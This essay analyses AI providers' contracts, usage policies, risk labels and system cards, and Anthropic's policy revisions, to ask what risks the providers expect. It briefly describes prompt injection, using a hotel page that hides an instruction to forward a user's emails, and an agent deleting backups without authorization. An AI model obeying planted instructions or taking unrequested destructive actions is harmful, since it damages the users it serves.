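# What AI providers' usage policies and terms reveal about the risks they expect

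## The documents and what each one does

Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) also publish rules and warnings about its use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a contract that users accept, a list of forbidden uses, extra clauses for particular products, help pages, and technical reports on how a model behaved in tests. OpenAI also puts warnings on some settings screens. Some of this text covers chatbots, which are programs that answer in writing, and a growing share covers agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, browsers, accounts or machines.

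A provider (the company that offers the model and writes the terms) sees more of how its systems fail, and of how people misuse them, than outsiders do, so its documents may be evidence of the risks it expects. To use a sentence from these documents as evidence, a reader has to know what kind of document it comes from, whom it binds and when it was in force. For example, a sentence that makes the user responsible for an agent's actions carries different weight in a contract than on a help page, and it may bind business customers but not private subscribers.

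### Contracts and the rules inside them

Terms of service are the contract between a provider and a user, who may be a person or a business building on the model. The provider writes them, and most users accept them unchanged. Consumers accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) by using ChatGPT. These terms cover age limits, payment, ownership of the model's output, warranty disclaimers, and arbitration. Users can lose their accounts if they breach the terms, or if OpenAI determines that their use could cause risk or harm to anyone, and they can appeal in either case. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to cut off, without notice, a user it believes to be in breach, and a subscriber who loses access for a violation gets no refund.

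Both companies use a general contract for many products and add service-specific terms for individual features. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) has sixteen sections, on subjects including synthetic voices, credit scores and the agents that OpenAI calls dots. These terms bind anyone who uses the features they cover, and breaking them is a breach of the contract. They override the main agreement where the two conflict.

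Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* contain the same rule for business customers. Such add-ons can also override promises made elsewhere. Some customers have a promise of "zero data retention", meaning that Anthropic will not keep what they send. One clause in the terms overrides that promise for any model Anthropic designates a "Covered Model", so Anthropic may retain the customer's data and review it for safety.

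The usage policy, or acceptable use policy, lists uses that the provider forbids or allows only under certain conditions. It is binding because users agree to follow it in the terms of service. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through another company's app. Many of those people have probably signed nothing with Anthropic, so in practice the company that runs the app bears most of the responsibility. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require that company and its users to comply with the policy, and if a third party sues Anthropic over a use that violated it, the company must defend Anthropic.

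Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors for violations, and the company can warn a user or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account. Users who break OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) can also lose access, and they can appeal. Anthropic may write restrictions that differ from the published ones into contracts with certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant approved partners exceptions case by case.

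When documents conflict, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract, the Services Agreement, gives priority to the order form (which records what the customer bought), then the service-specific terms, then the agreement itself, and finally OpenAI's policies, including the usage policy. A permission in an order form therefore overrides a prohibition on the public policy page. (The contract also counts the service-specific terms among the policies, which gives them two ranks. Presumably the higher one applies.) Despite the usage policy's low rank, a business that breaks it under this contract still loses its protection against claims for indirect losses such as lost profits.

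### Guidance, labels and test reports

Help-center guidance explains the rules with examples. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists things that users may not have an agent do, such as click farming, flooding a crisis helpline with messages or reporting people in bulk through abuse forms. Anthropic presents the list as "non-exhaustive illustrations" of the usage policy, so a user who ignores it would normally breach the policy and be subject to the penalties already described.

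It is less clear whether the help page binds anyone on its own. Anthropic's consumer contract requires users to follow the guidelines and supplemental terms posted on its services, which include associated websites. If supplemental terms conflict with the contract, the supplemental terms govern. Read literally, this could let a help page override the contract it explains, though Anthropic probably doesn't intend that. OpenAI also requires consumers to comply with any "documentation, guidelines, or policies" it makes available, but it doesn't specify whether they take precedence over its terms.

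An in-product risk label is a warning that the provider displays beside a feature or setting. In February 2026, OpenAI began using a common "Elevated Risk" label for certain features of ChatGPT, its browser Atlas and its coding agent Codex (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). A developer who opens the setting that gives Codex internet access sees the label, with an explanation of what changes and what could go wrong. The most common problem is prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page, email or file makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an agent comparing hotels might read a hidden instruction on one hotel's page to forward the user's emails to a stranger.

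The label doesn't require users to do anything, so they can't breach it, but it still has legal consequences. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* describes labelled features as optional "early access", offered outside the company's standard warranties. OpenAI's contracts use "early access" as one of the phrases that define beta services, for which the company disclaims all warranties and gives no indemnity. Switching on a labelled feature therefore probably puts the user under the beta terms. The help page isn't part of OpenAI's order of precedence, but the beta clause is in the Service terms, which rank above the main agreement.

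A system card is a provider's report on a model's tested abilities, failures and safeguards. One example is Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas, a service that archives and tracks companies' policy documents, captured a copy in July 2026 and lists a disclosure about agent safety and prompt injection among the card's topics. Users do not accept a system card and cannot breach one. OpenAI's order of precedence does not include system cards, and Anthropic does not name them among the documents that make up its commercial contract.

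In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised business customers that its services would conform in all material respects with the "Documentation", which it defined as documentation that it provides to the customer or otherwise makes publicly available. A customer's lawyer could argue that this definition includes published system cards, so the services must conform with them too. That is a stretch, since the term more naturally means technical manuals, but the definition does not exclude them.

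### Who bears a loss

A warranty is a promise about quality, and a warranty disclaimer states that the provider isn't making one. For example, OpenAI's terms state that it does not promise accurate answers, which would include an answer from ChatGPT that gives someone the wrong tax deadline. Such disclaimers, including the "as is" wording that both companies use, long predate AI.

A liability cap limits how much the provider must pay even when an arbitrator or court finds it responsible. A consumer who paid OpenAI $240 for a service over the past year and lost $5,000 through OpenAI's fault could recover at most $240, unless local law overrides the cap.

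An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain legal claims. Either the provider or the customer can make one. If a lender uses Claude in a way the usage policy forbids and a rejected applicant sues Anthropic over it, the lender has to pay for Anthropic's defense and any judgment. If a publisher sues a paying business customer for copyright infringement over text from Claude, Anthropic has to do the same for the customer, subject to a list of exclusions.

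These clauses determine who bears a loss, with little regard to its cause. The cause matters a lot for agents, because not every loss involves an attacker, as prompt injection does. In an unauthorized model action, an agent does something its user neither asked for nor allowed, without any outside interference. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder might treat the backups as clutter and delete them too.

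In its consumer contract, Anthropic uses the term "Actions" for things its services do on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. Users must acknowledge that Actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", which covers errors as minor as a mistyped date and as serious as a deleted backup. The contract also makes users responsible for all Actions.

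### From chatbot to machine operator

How much any of these clauses matters depends on what the product can do before a person looks. The range runs roughly as follows.

- **Chatbot.** The system writes text, and nothing else happens until the person reading it acts.
- **Assistant connected to apps.** The system exchanges information with other services and can act through them. OpenAI gives the example of requesting a reservation on a restaurant's website.
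- **Browser or coding agent.** The system works through a task in many steps, on web pages or in a body of code. Codex belongs here, particularly once a developer has given it network access.
- **Always-on agent.** The system keeps working towards standing goals when the user is not present. OpenAI's dots sit towards this end of the range: users decide what access, authority and instructions to give them, and OpenAI's clause on them provides for purchases.
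- **Agent controlling physical equipment.** The system's output moves a vehicle, runs a press or doses a patient.

These steps are a scale for the reader and do not match any provider's product list. One product can also sit on different steps depending on how its user sets it up. For example, Anthropic's policy sets special requirements for when equipment that could hurt someone acts on the model's output without human approval. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the equipment or a controller independent of the model must limit things like speed or force. These requirements do not apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the machine runs them, so the same robot arm running the same model can be subject to them at one time and not at another.

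### Consumer and business contracts

Each provider has at least two main contracts, and it is easy to quote the wrong one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a good trap. According to Anthropic's index of its terms, a person who uses Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan is under the consumer contract. A person who uses it through the API (the interface by which developers connect their own software to the model) or a Team or Enterprise plan is under the commercial one. The same split applies to another of its agents, Claude Cowork. There is no single answer to what the terms for Claude Code are, and the two possible answers differ on points that matter:

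| | Anthropic's consumer contract | Anthropic's commercial contract |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the user's material | Anthropic may do it unless the user opts out; it may still use feedback and material flagged for safety review | Anthropic may not, unless the customer opts into a partner program |
| Indemnity | The user covers Anthropic | Anthropic covers certain intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims over its inputs and over forbidden uses |
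| Disputes | Courts in San Francisco | Mostly arbitration, in San Francisco or Dublin |
| Changes to the terms | Continued use counts as agreement | They take effect 30 days after posting or notice, or at once where the law has changed |

Anthropic's commercial contract also lacks the defined term "Actions" and refers only to inputs and outputs. Anyone who compared the agent wording in Anthropic's consumer contract with OpenAI's business agreement would therefore mistake a difference between audiences for a difference between companies. Indemnities carry the same risk. Anthropic's consumer contract requires one from every user, while OpenAI's consumer terms require one only from businesses and organizations.

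OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* replace its ordinary consumer contract for residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Elsewhere too, both companies concede that local law may override some of their disclaimers and limits, so a court may enforce less than the terms say.

### Dating a text

A policy's "updated" or "published" date is usually the day the provider issued the text, and its "effective" date is the day the text becomes binding. These can be weeks apart. OpenAI logged its latest changes to the usage policies on October 21, 2026, but the old rules applied until the changes took effect on November 20. The year before, Anthropic announced changes in its *Usage policy update* (2025) on August 15 and applied them from September 15. The effective date determines which rules a user had to follow on a given day, but the announcement date is a better guide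 to what a provider was worried about and when, because it is closer to the decision.

Some pages give only one of the two dates. OpenAI's Service terms are marked "Updated: November 13, 2026" but have no effective date. A consumer has to work out when changes take effect from the main contract, in which OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user and makes all others effective on posting.

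Help pages are harder to cite reliably, because OpenAI dates them with phrases like "15 days ago" and rewrites them in place. After the November changes took effect, OpenAI retitled *We’re updating our Usage Policies* as *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) and rewrote it in the past tense. A quotation from such a page is of little use without the date it was copied.

The providers' own archives are the best source for the main documents. Anthropic keeps superseded policies online. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), for instance, has a banner saying that a newer version has replaced it, an effective date of June 6, 2024, and a link to the previous version. OpenAI links to earlier versions from its current pages and still hosts its *Business Terms* (2023). OpenAI's usage policies end with a changelog that goes back to February 2021. The changelog is useful for finding when something changed,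 but its entries are OpenAI's own summaries, often a single line, so readers have to compare the full texts to see what OpenAI added or removed.

Outside trackers fill some gaps. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) lists OpenAI's Services Agreement as updated on December 1, 2025, which makes the May 2025 text an older version. But trackers detect any change to a page. An entry in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026) gives an "effective date" of May 23, 2026 for a change that affected only the language menu. A timeline built from such entries would wrongly show OpenAI revising its rules that day.

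A usage policy's effective date, even if correct, is not enough to determine which version binds a particular business. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI held a customer to the policies in force on the latest of the agreement's effective date, the most recent order form or the most recent renewal. If the customer then started using a newly added service, the policies in force at that time applied. Two companies using the same model at the same time could therefore have been under different usage policies, and the public page would have matched at most one of them.

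## Three accounts of why a clause is there

Even when we can date a clause correctly, we may not know why it is there. Providers say their usage policies respond to what they have seen models and users do. A contract lawyer would probably reply that most of the surrounding wording is protection any software company would want. Critics think providers know how their systems fail and use the terms to make users responsible for those failures. Each explanation is plausible for some clauses but not all.

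### The providers' account

According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company revises its policy every year in response to its models' growing capabilities and customer feedback. It based parts of the latest version on misuse it had observed over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. In the usage policy, Anthropic promises further changes as risks evolve "or as we learn about unanticipated risks". OpenAI similarly says, "We update as we learn", which includes relaxing rules that are too strict as well as adding protections.

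The best argument for taking this at face value is that providers can see how their models are misused. Anthropic reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Few outsiders could have traced those networks to a particular model. A provider that discovers such misuse also has good reason to prohibit it in the policy, because the staff who close accounts need a rule to cite and honest customers need to know what is prohibited.

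Relaxed rules fit this account too. In August 2025 Anthropic narrowed a ban on all lobbying and campaign content after users told it that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. A company that cared only about its legal exposure would have left the ban alone, though a wish to please paying customers would also explain the change. Anthropic said it had imposed the original ban because of the "unknown risks" of AI-generated content for democratic processes. A prohibition can therefore reflect a provider's uncertainty about a risk, and this one was not evidence that Anthropic had caught people manipulating elections with Claude.

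Neither company claims that observed misuse explains every change. Anthropic listed user feedback, product changes, regulation and its own enforcement priorities as reasons for the 2025 revision, and it described most of the 2026 changes as clarifications of existing rules. OpenAI's list of its November 2026 changes includes both protections for children and a restriction on training rival models, which protects OpenAI's business but may also have other purposes.

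The account is also limited in scope. Both companies offer it for their usage policies, but in these explanations neither company traces a warranty disclaimer or a liability cap to failures it has observed. A reader who extends the account to those clauses is making their own inference.

### The drafting account

A lawyer may write a clause about an event the company thinks is very unlikely, because adding a sentence to a contract costs almost nothing and leaving it out can be very expensive. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a sentence has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of saving the company from a $100 million judgment. The sentence is then worth $1,000 a year on average, well above the cost of the few minutes a lawyer spent adding it.

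Leaving a term out can also have legal consequences. Under US commercial law, a merchant who sells goods without mentioning quality usually promises by default that they are fit for ordinary use. Lawyers therefore disclaim that promise out of habit, whether the product is a calculator app or an AI agent.

There is decent evidence that software companies did this long before they sold AI. Hillman and Barakat, in *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, sampled companies that sold software online and found that virtually all of them promised quality on their websites and disclaimed the promise in their licences. Most of these sellers presumably thought their software worked. Warranty and liability terms were already common enough for *What's in a Standard Form Contract?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2007) to document how often they appeared across 647 software licences.

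More recent counts are less reliable. The policy tracker ConductAtlas found disclaimers of implied warranties on 292 of the 352 platforms it covers, or 83% (ConductAtlas' *Express Disclaimer of All Implied Warranties*). That sounds about right, but its categories are loose. It puts OpenAI's clause making users "solely responsible" for what they do with connected apps in the same category as Glassdoor's instruction to keep passwords secret, and finds that category on 282 platforms (ConductAtlas' *User Solely Responsible For App Actions*). It also labels a very similar Anthropic warranty disclaimer "rare", found on 2 of 325 platforms (ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability and Disclaimer of Warranties*).

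ConductAtlas's individual examples are more useful than its totals. For example, it quotes the terms of ActiveCampaign, an email-marketing company, under which customers "ASSUME THE ENTIRE RISK" as to the service's quality and performance, wording that is not specific to AI.

Drafting habit explains why a contract disclaims merchantability, but the drafting account does worse with clauses that no template would contain. It doesn't explain why a usage policy requires a machine to stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Claude.

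### The risk-transfer account

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful case that the terms are unfair. The study used 59 questions to assess the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. Two people coded each service, and someone with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. None of the six companies gave any assurance about performance, stability or accuracy. All six made users liable for what they typed and for what the model produced, and none accepted liability for either.

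They object mainly that users don't fully control the output, which depends on the user's prompt but also on a model that the company alone trained and on hidden instructions that the company adds to each conversation. A user who gets an unlawful answer can only reword the prompt, which may not work. Pandit and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After people used it to produce child sexual abuse material, X reiterated that only users were responsible for outputs.

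A study of 13 AI providers by Lilian Edwards and colleagues found that the terms assigned the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content unconditionally to the user. Edwards and colleagues thought the providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like a site that hosts other people's uploads. The comparison fits poorly because the providers' own systems generate the content. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) reports the same tendency to shift responsibility onto users in the terms of coding tools.

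Less careful critics go further and treat such clauses as admissions. The blog post *Microsoft wrote the perfect confession and you'll pay the bill* discusses Microsoft's consumer terms for Copilot, which described the assistant as "solely for entertainment purposes" and told people not to rely on it for important advice. The post argues that companies write terms of use deliberately, with every word meant for court. That may well be true, but it supports the drafting account at least as much, because a company can write terms for court without anyone there believing them. Microsoft is unlikely to believe that people use Copilot only for entertainment.

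The risk-transfer account claims both that the terms place losses on users and that providers know about the failures behind those losses. Pandit and colleagues show the first claim well, but a contract can't establish the second by itself. Their argument from control doesn't depend on the second claim, and would hold even if a company didn't know how often its model went wrong. They also accept that many of the problems they found apply to online services in general. Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak, whose work they cite, had found limits on liability at Google, Facebook and Twitter before those companies offered generative AI.

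### One clause read three ways

The warranty section of Anthropic's consumer contract places use of its services, materials and Actions "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". (Materials are what the user submits and what Claude writes back.)

On the providers' account, this is a frank warning. Anthropic opens the section by admitting that there are things it "can't guarantee", and explains that it puts them in capitals so that people will see them. Elsewhere in the contract, it describes language models as technologies "still improving in accuracy, reliability and safety" and tells users to check outputs and Actions independently before relying on them. On this account, the warning mentions "Actions" because Claude now does more than write. But the warning is close to useless because it covers every use of every product, which gives a reader no idea what to watch for.

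A contract drafter would find the clause unremarkable. Without the word "Actions", it would fit a spreadsheet licence from twenty years ago. The next lines disclaim warranties of title, merchantability and non-infringement, which are old categories of sales law. Treude notes that capitals are standard for warranty exclusions. The same contract puts the use of other companies' content, services and integrations at the user's "own risk", though Anthropic presumably has no private knowledge of how often all of those fail.

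A critic would read the sentence together with the terms around it. Users are responsible for all Actions. They must cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to their use of the service, even if they broke no rule. Anthropic also excludes liability for damages "EVEN IF THE DAMAGES ARE FORESEEABLE". That phrase is there because of the law of damages. Courts often limit contract damages to losses that the parties could have foreseen, so an exclusion that left those out would give Anthropic little protection. The phrase would probably be there whatever Anthropic foresaw, even though it can look like an admission that Anthropic foresees the damages.

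The drafting account best explains how this sentence came to exist, and the risk-transfer account accurately describes its effect. The two are compatible. Even if tests showed that Claude never took an unauthorized action, Anthropic would almost certainly keep the sentence, because it would still want protection against outages, wrong answers and lawsuits nobody had thought of. So the sentence is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects Claude to do.

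### When a clause is evidence of belief

That hypothetical is an informal version of a general test. A clause is evidence that a provider holds a belief only if the provider would be less likely to publish the clause without the belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. Let B be the belief and C the clause:

P(B given C) = P(C given B) × P(B) ÷ [P(C given B) × P(B) + P(C given not B) × P(not B)]

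Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a provider expects its agents to cause serious losses fairly often, and then finds an "at your own risk" clause. If a provider with that belief would include the clause with probability 0.95, and one without that belief would include it with probability 0.90, the clause should raise the reader's estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 51% (0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45)).

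A specific clause can be much stronger evidence. Anthropic's current usage policy forbids people from setting up networks of sites that pose as unaffiliated sources so that search engines and AI systems pick up their claims. The clause suggests that the provider believes people already misuse models in this way. A drafter who had seen no reports of the tactic could have thought of it, but probably wouldn't have. If the probability of including the clause is 0.40 with that belief and 0.05 without it, the same 50% starting point rises to about 89%.

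All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The last column of the table applies the same rule to a provider that omits the clause.

| Type of clause | Probability given the belief | Probability without it | Belief after finding the clause | Belief after finding it missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disclaimer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Specific clause | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% | 39% |

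How strongly a clause suggests that a provider holds the belief depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A provider that holds the belief is still fairly unlikely to include the specific clause, but it is eight times as likely to do so as a provider that doesn't. For the standard disclaimer, the ratio is about 1.06.

When nearly every provider includes a disclaimer, its absence should change a reader's estimate more than its presence does. With these numbers, a missing disclaimer lowers the probability from 50% to 33%, as the last column shows. But hardly any provider omits one, so researchers can rarely use this evidence.

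A contract's length is also weak evidence. Ten standard disclaimers would raise a reader's estimate from 50% to about 63% if each were independent evidence. They aren't independent, because a lawyer who uses a template usually pastes in all ten together, so a reader who thinks a long contract "must mean something" is mostly counting one template many times.

The hard part is estimating how likely the clause would be if the provider didn't hold the belief. For a standard disclaimer, services without AI give a rough estimate, which is why Hillman and Barakat's sample matters. For a specific clause, a reader has to look for another cause, such as a new law, a demand from a big customer or a competitor's policy. Suppose a new law gave a provider that had seen no misuse a 30% chance of including the clause, instead of 5%. If the 0.40 stayed the same, the 89% would fall to about 57%. There is also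 some risk of cherry-picking, because a usage policy with a hundred items will contain a few that look oddly specific, and people quote those.

How much a clause can show also depends on the belief being tested. Readers should be nearly certain, before reading any clause, that the provider thinks its agent could conceivably delete something important, so no clause could add much support. The belief that the provider expects this to happen to one user in a thousand is more substantial, but very few clauses would bear on it. Critics sometimes find support for the weaker belief and then write as though they had shown the stronger one.

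### Warranties as signals of quality

A promise to pay when something goes wrong ought to be stronger evidence than a disclaimer, because almost everyone uses disclaimers, while a promise to pay costs money. Economists developed this idea for ordinary goods, and Wehrt's *Warranties* (1998) surveys their models, including one that Michael Spence published in 1977.

Suppose two sellers offer the same kind of machine, and a buyer loses $1,000 if it breaks. The careless seller spends $100 on each machine, and 10% of them fail. The careful seller spends $150, and 2% fail. Buyers can't tell the machines apart, so without warranties the careless seller wins the sale by charging $100.

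If each seller promises to cover the full loss, the careless one has to charge $100 plus 10% of $1,000, or $200, and the careful one $150 plus 2% of $1,000, or $170. The careful seller is now cheaper, so the warranty distinguishes the two. In general, the careful seller can charge less if its production cost plus its expected warranty payments come to less than the careless seller's. Advertising can't do this by itself, because a careless seller can also advertise. A warranty is credible because courts enforce it and because it costs more to honor when the product is bad.

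Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached a stronger conclusion for a market with a single seller. A buyer who dislikes risk will pay the most for a product with a full warranty, so offering one should suit both sides. If the seller offers less, a rational buyer will conclude that the seller is hiding poor quality. Unlike Spence's buyers, who need to know how warranties and quality go together across many sellers, Grossman's buyers only need to think about why this seller offers less than a full warranty.

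Part of this model doesn't seem to fit software. Applied directly to AI contracts, it implies that consumers should assume the worst of Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither offers them a warranty. But it implies the same of almost every software company in Hillman and Barakat's sample.

Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but what an AI agent does also depends on its instructions, the accounts it can reach and whether anyone checks its work. Wehrt reports that sellers commonly limit or exclude warranties where the buyer's care affects the outcome. For example, a car maker that expects its engines to last may still refuse to pay for one that a customer ran without oil.

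The models also apply only if buyers respond to the terms, and most buyers never see them. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler followed the browsing of 47,399 households across 81 online software retailers. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* reports that she and her colleagues found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence. If hardly anyone opens it, offering a better warranty has little effect on how many consumers a provider gains or loses. Business customers' lawyers do read contracts, so an indemnity that a provider offers to businesses may be a better signal than anything in its consumer terms.

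Spence showed that when buyers who are indifferent to risk underestimate how often a product fails, competing sellers will offer no warranty at all. Such buyers see no point in paying for protection they don't expect to need. If users overestimate how reliable an agent is, even the provider of an unusually safe agent would have little reason to offer a warranty. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, questions the assumption that every buyer with a valid claim makes it. If many don't bother, a careless seller can afford a generous warranty, and buyers learn less from the promise.

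One point in Wehrt's survey does favour the critics. The warranty literature concentrates on manufacturing flaws, which affect only some units. A design flaw affects every unit, and a supplier that knows about one won't offer a warranty. A weakness to prompt injection is closer to a design flaw, because every user of the same model is exposed to it, and one successful attack could produce thousands of claims in a week. A provider might refuse to cover such losses because it knows the weakness is there or because it can't rule out an unknown one that would affect every user at once, and an outsider can't tell which from the refusal.

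Grossman also modelled disclosure without warranties. Suppose a box holds up to 100 apples and the seller, who can't lie, says that there are at least six. A rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. By the same logic, a provider that omits a test result from a system card should expect readers to assume that the result was bad.

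Readers can draw conclusions from a provider's silence about a test result only if they know the provider has the result and somebody can check what it publishes. Outsiders usually don't know which tests a provider ran, and often can't repeat them. A test's absence from a system card is therefore worth noticing mainly when there is independent reason to think the provider ran it, for example because it reported the same test for an earlier model.

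### What each account predicts

The accounts are only worth separating if they lead to different expectations about the documents. They do, at least in their pure forms.

| | Providers' account | Drafting account | Risk-transfer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy changes | Rules change soon after new misuse or new abilities, and some loosen when a fear proves exaggerated | Rules change after new laws, lawsuits or rivals' revisions, and disclaimers barely change | Revisions add to what users owe faster than to what the provider owes |
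| Clauses on agents | New clauses name particular failures and differ between products | Old wording gains a new noun, such as "Actions", and covers weak and strong agents alike | Users answer for more as agents become more independent, although they control less |
| User duties | Duties would reduce harm if people followed them, and the provider supplies the tools to do so | Duties are broad and generic | Users can't carry out many of the duties, which mainly help the provider to refuse claims |
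| System cards | Risks that testers find turn up in policies and product warnings | Terms stay the same whatever testers find | Cards describe failures that the terms leave with users |
| Money | The provider pays for losses where it trusts its safeguards | Caps and exclusions resemble those for ordinary software | The provider covers cheap risks and excludes the failures it has seen |

A disclaimer that never changes does little to separate the drafting account from the providers' account, because both can explain it. Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, in a paper whose abstract appears on the blog of the consumer group Public Citizen, propose that sellers revise a term more often when using it teaches them what it costs. A company that offers a warranty learns from the claims it receives, while one that disclaimed everything from the start receives no such claims and has little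 to learn from. A provider that enforces its usage policy, however, sees what people try to do. Even a provider that wrote its rules entirely from experience might therefore rewrite its usage policy every year and leave its disclaimers alone.

The date of a policy change can also mislead. A public incident often brings a lawsuit, a proposed law and a policy change within a few months, so the date fits the providers' account and the drafting account equally well. Comparing contracts that cover the same model gives clearer evidence. For instance, UK residents have a separate consumer contract with Anthropic's Irish company for the same Claude. Where two such contracts give different protection, beliefs about the model can't explain the difference, and law is the most likely explanation.

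Terms about who pays for losses may be the hardest to fake. Announcing a concern for users or copying a rival's warning costs a provider almost nothing, but agreeing to pay for an agent's mistakes is expensive if the mistakes are common. A promise to pay for unauthorized model actions would therefore be good evidence that a provider expected few of them, or at least small losses from them. A refusal is harder to interpret, because it could come from known failures, uncertainty, or a lawyer's use of a standard form.

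## How prohibitions change with observed misuse

If the providers' account is right, new rules should follow new kinds of misuse. This is easiest to check for Anthropic, which archives its old policies and publishes threat reports, which are case studies of people it caught misusing Claude. Anthropic has also twice cited a threat report when explaining changes to its policy.

Anthropic's usage policy has had five versions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, gives their effective dates as September 15, 2023; June 6, 2024; June 26, 2024; September 15, 2025; and November 12, 2026.

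| In force from | Main additions | Narrowed or dropped | Reasons Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The original list, including malware, weapons, fake reviews and covert tracking | | Keeping users safe and use responsible |
| June 2024 | A section on critical infrastructure; four more high-risk areas, one of them automated publishing | The ban on automated loan, job and housing decisions becomes a duty of human review; the ban on sports betting goes | Clarity; "more specific risk levels" |
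| September 2025 | A section on computer and network systems; biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons by name | The blanket ban on campaign and lobbying content | More capable agents; the March 2025 threat report; user feedback |
| November 2026 | A section on deceptive campaigns; weapons software and armed drones; rules for physical equipment | Automated publishing leaves the high-risk list; a ban on personalized vote targeting goes | Claude's longer, more independent work; misuse in influence operations, weapons and surveillance |

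### What Anthropic changed

Most of the prohibitions are older than the published reports of misuse. Anthropic published its first threat report in 2025, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) already banned malware, phishing, breaking into computer systems, designing weapons, and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", a social media term for networks of accounts that hide their common control. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) counted 69 prohibited uses in Anthropic's April 2024 policy, more than in any of the other 29 developers' policies he studied.

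Anthropic may have caught some of these uses early on without disclosing it. But the 2023 list also covers spam, pyramid schemes, plagiarism and sports betting, which are common problems across the internet. Anthropic could have compiled much of the list from other companies' rules without watching anyone use Claude.

The June 2024 revision was largely a reorganization, and the reasons Anthropic gave were about drafting. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* uses the phrase "more specific risk levels", and a May 2024 addition to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* gave "greater clarity" as the aim. But some of the rules also changed in substance. In 2023, businesses could not use Claude for automated decisions about loans, jobs or housing. The 2024 version let Claude take part in such decisions if a qualified professional reviewed them. A lender's lawyer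 would find the second version much easier to approve, although it could be read as the same rule, since a reviewed decision is no longer automated.

The 2025 version is the first with a stated link to misuse. Earlier versions covered hacking in a few general lines, which the 2024 version placed mostly under privacy. The 2025 version replaced them with a detailed section called "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems". According to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, the section bans finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, creating or distributing malware, and building tools for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The section now also covers automated tools for compromising many systems at once and remote access hidden in a device's firmware. Security researchers can still look for vulnerabilities if the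 system's owner agrees.

Anthropic justified the section by citing the risks of large-scale abuse, malware and cyberattacks described in its March 2025 threat report, and rapid progress in agents, including its own product Claude Code. So even here the company was partly responding to what its models had become able to do.

The same version named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons for the first time, along with high-yield explosives, as AIChief's *Anthropic Expands Safety Rules for Claude AI* reported. Anthropic gave no reason for this change in its announcement, which summarized only some of the changes. The earlier ban on weapons "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" already covered a nerve agent, so naming the categories changed the emphasis more than the rule. Still, perhaps the gravest addition of 2025 came without any reported misuse to explain it, which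 is awkward for the providers' account.

### The 2026 revision

The biggest addition in November 2026 was a section called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Anthropic acknowledged that it had already prohibited this activity, but in rules scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Earlier versions of the policy confirm this. The 2023 version had a separate line on coordinated inauthentic behavior, which Anthropic removed in June 2024 when it spread the subject over several sections. The current version has a separate line again.

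Part of the section does go further than the 2023 and 2024 texts, by covering people who build, sell or raise money for the tools of a deceptive campaign, even if they never run one. A firm that used Claude to write software for creating thousands of fake accounts, then sold it to a political party, would breach the policy before the party posted anything. This matches the misuse Anthropic had described, in which some operators were commercial firms.

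The weapons section changed in a similar way. The 2024 policy banned producing or designing weapons and other systems meant to kill or injure. A programmer could argue that aiming software for someone else's gun wasn't a weapon. The 2026 policy rules out that argument by banning software or components for operating or testing weapons, including for targeting and fire control. It also bans mounting weapons on drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform, and it mentions "retrofitted hardware", which would cover a shop-bought quadcopter fitted with a grenade release.

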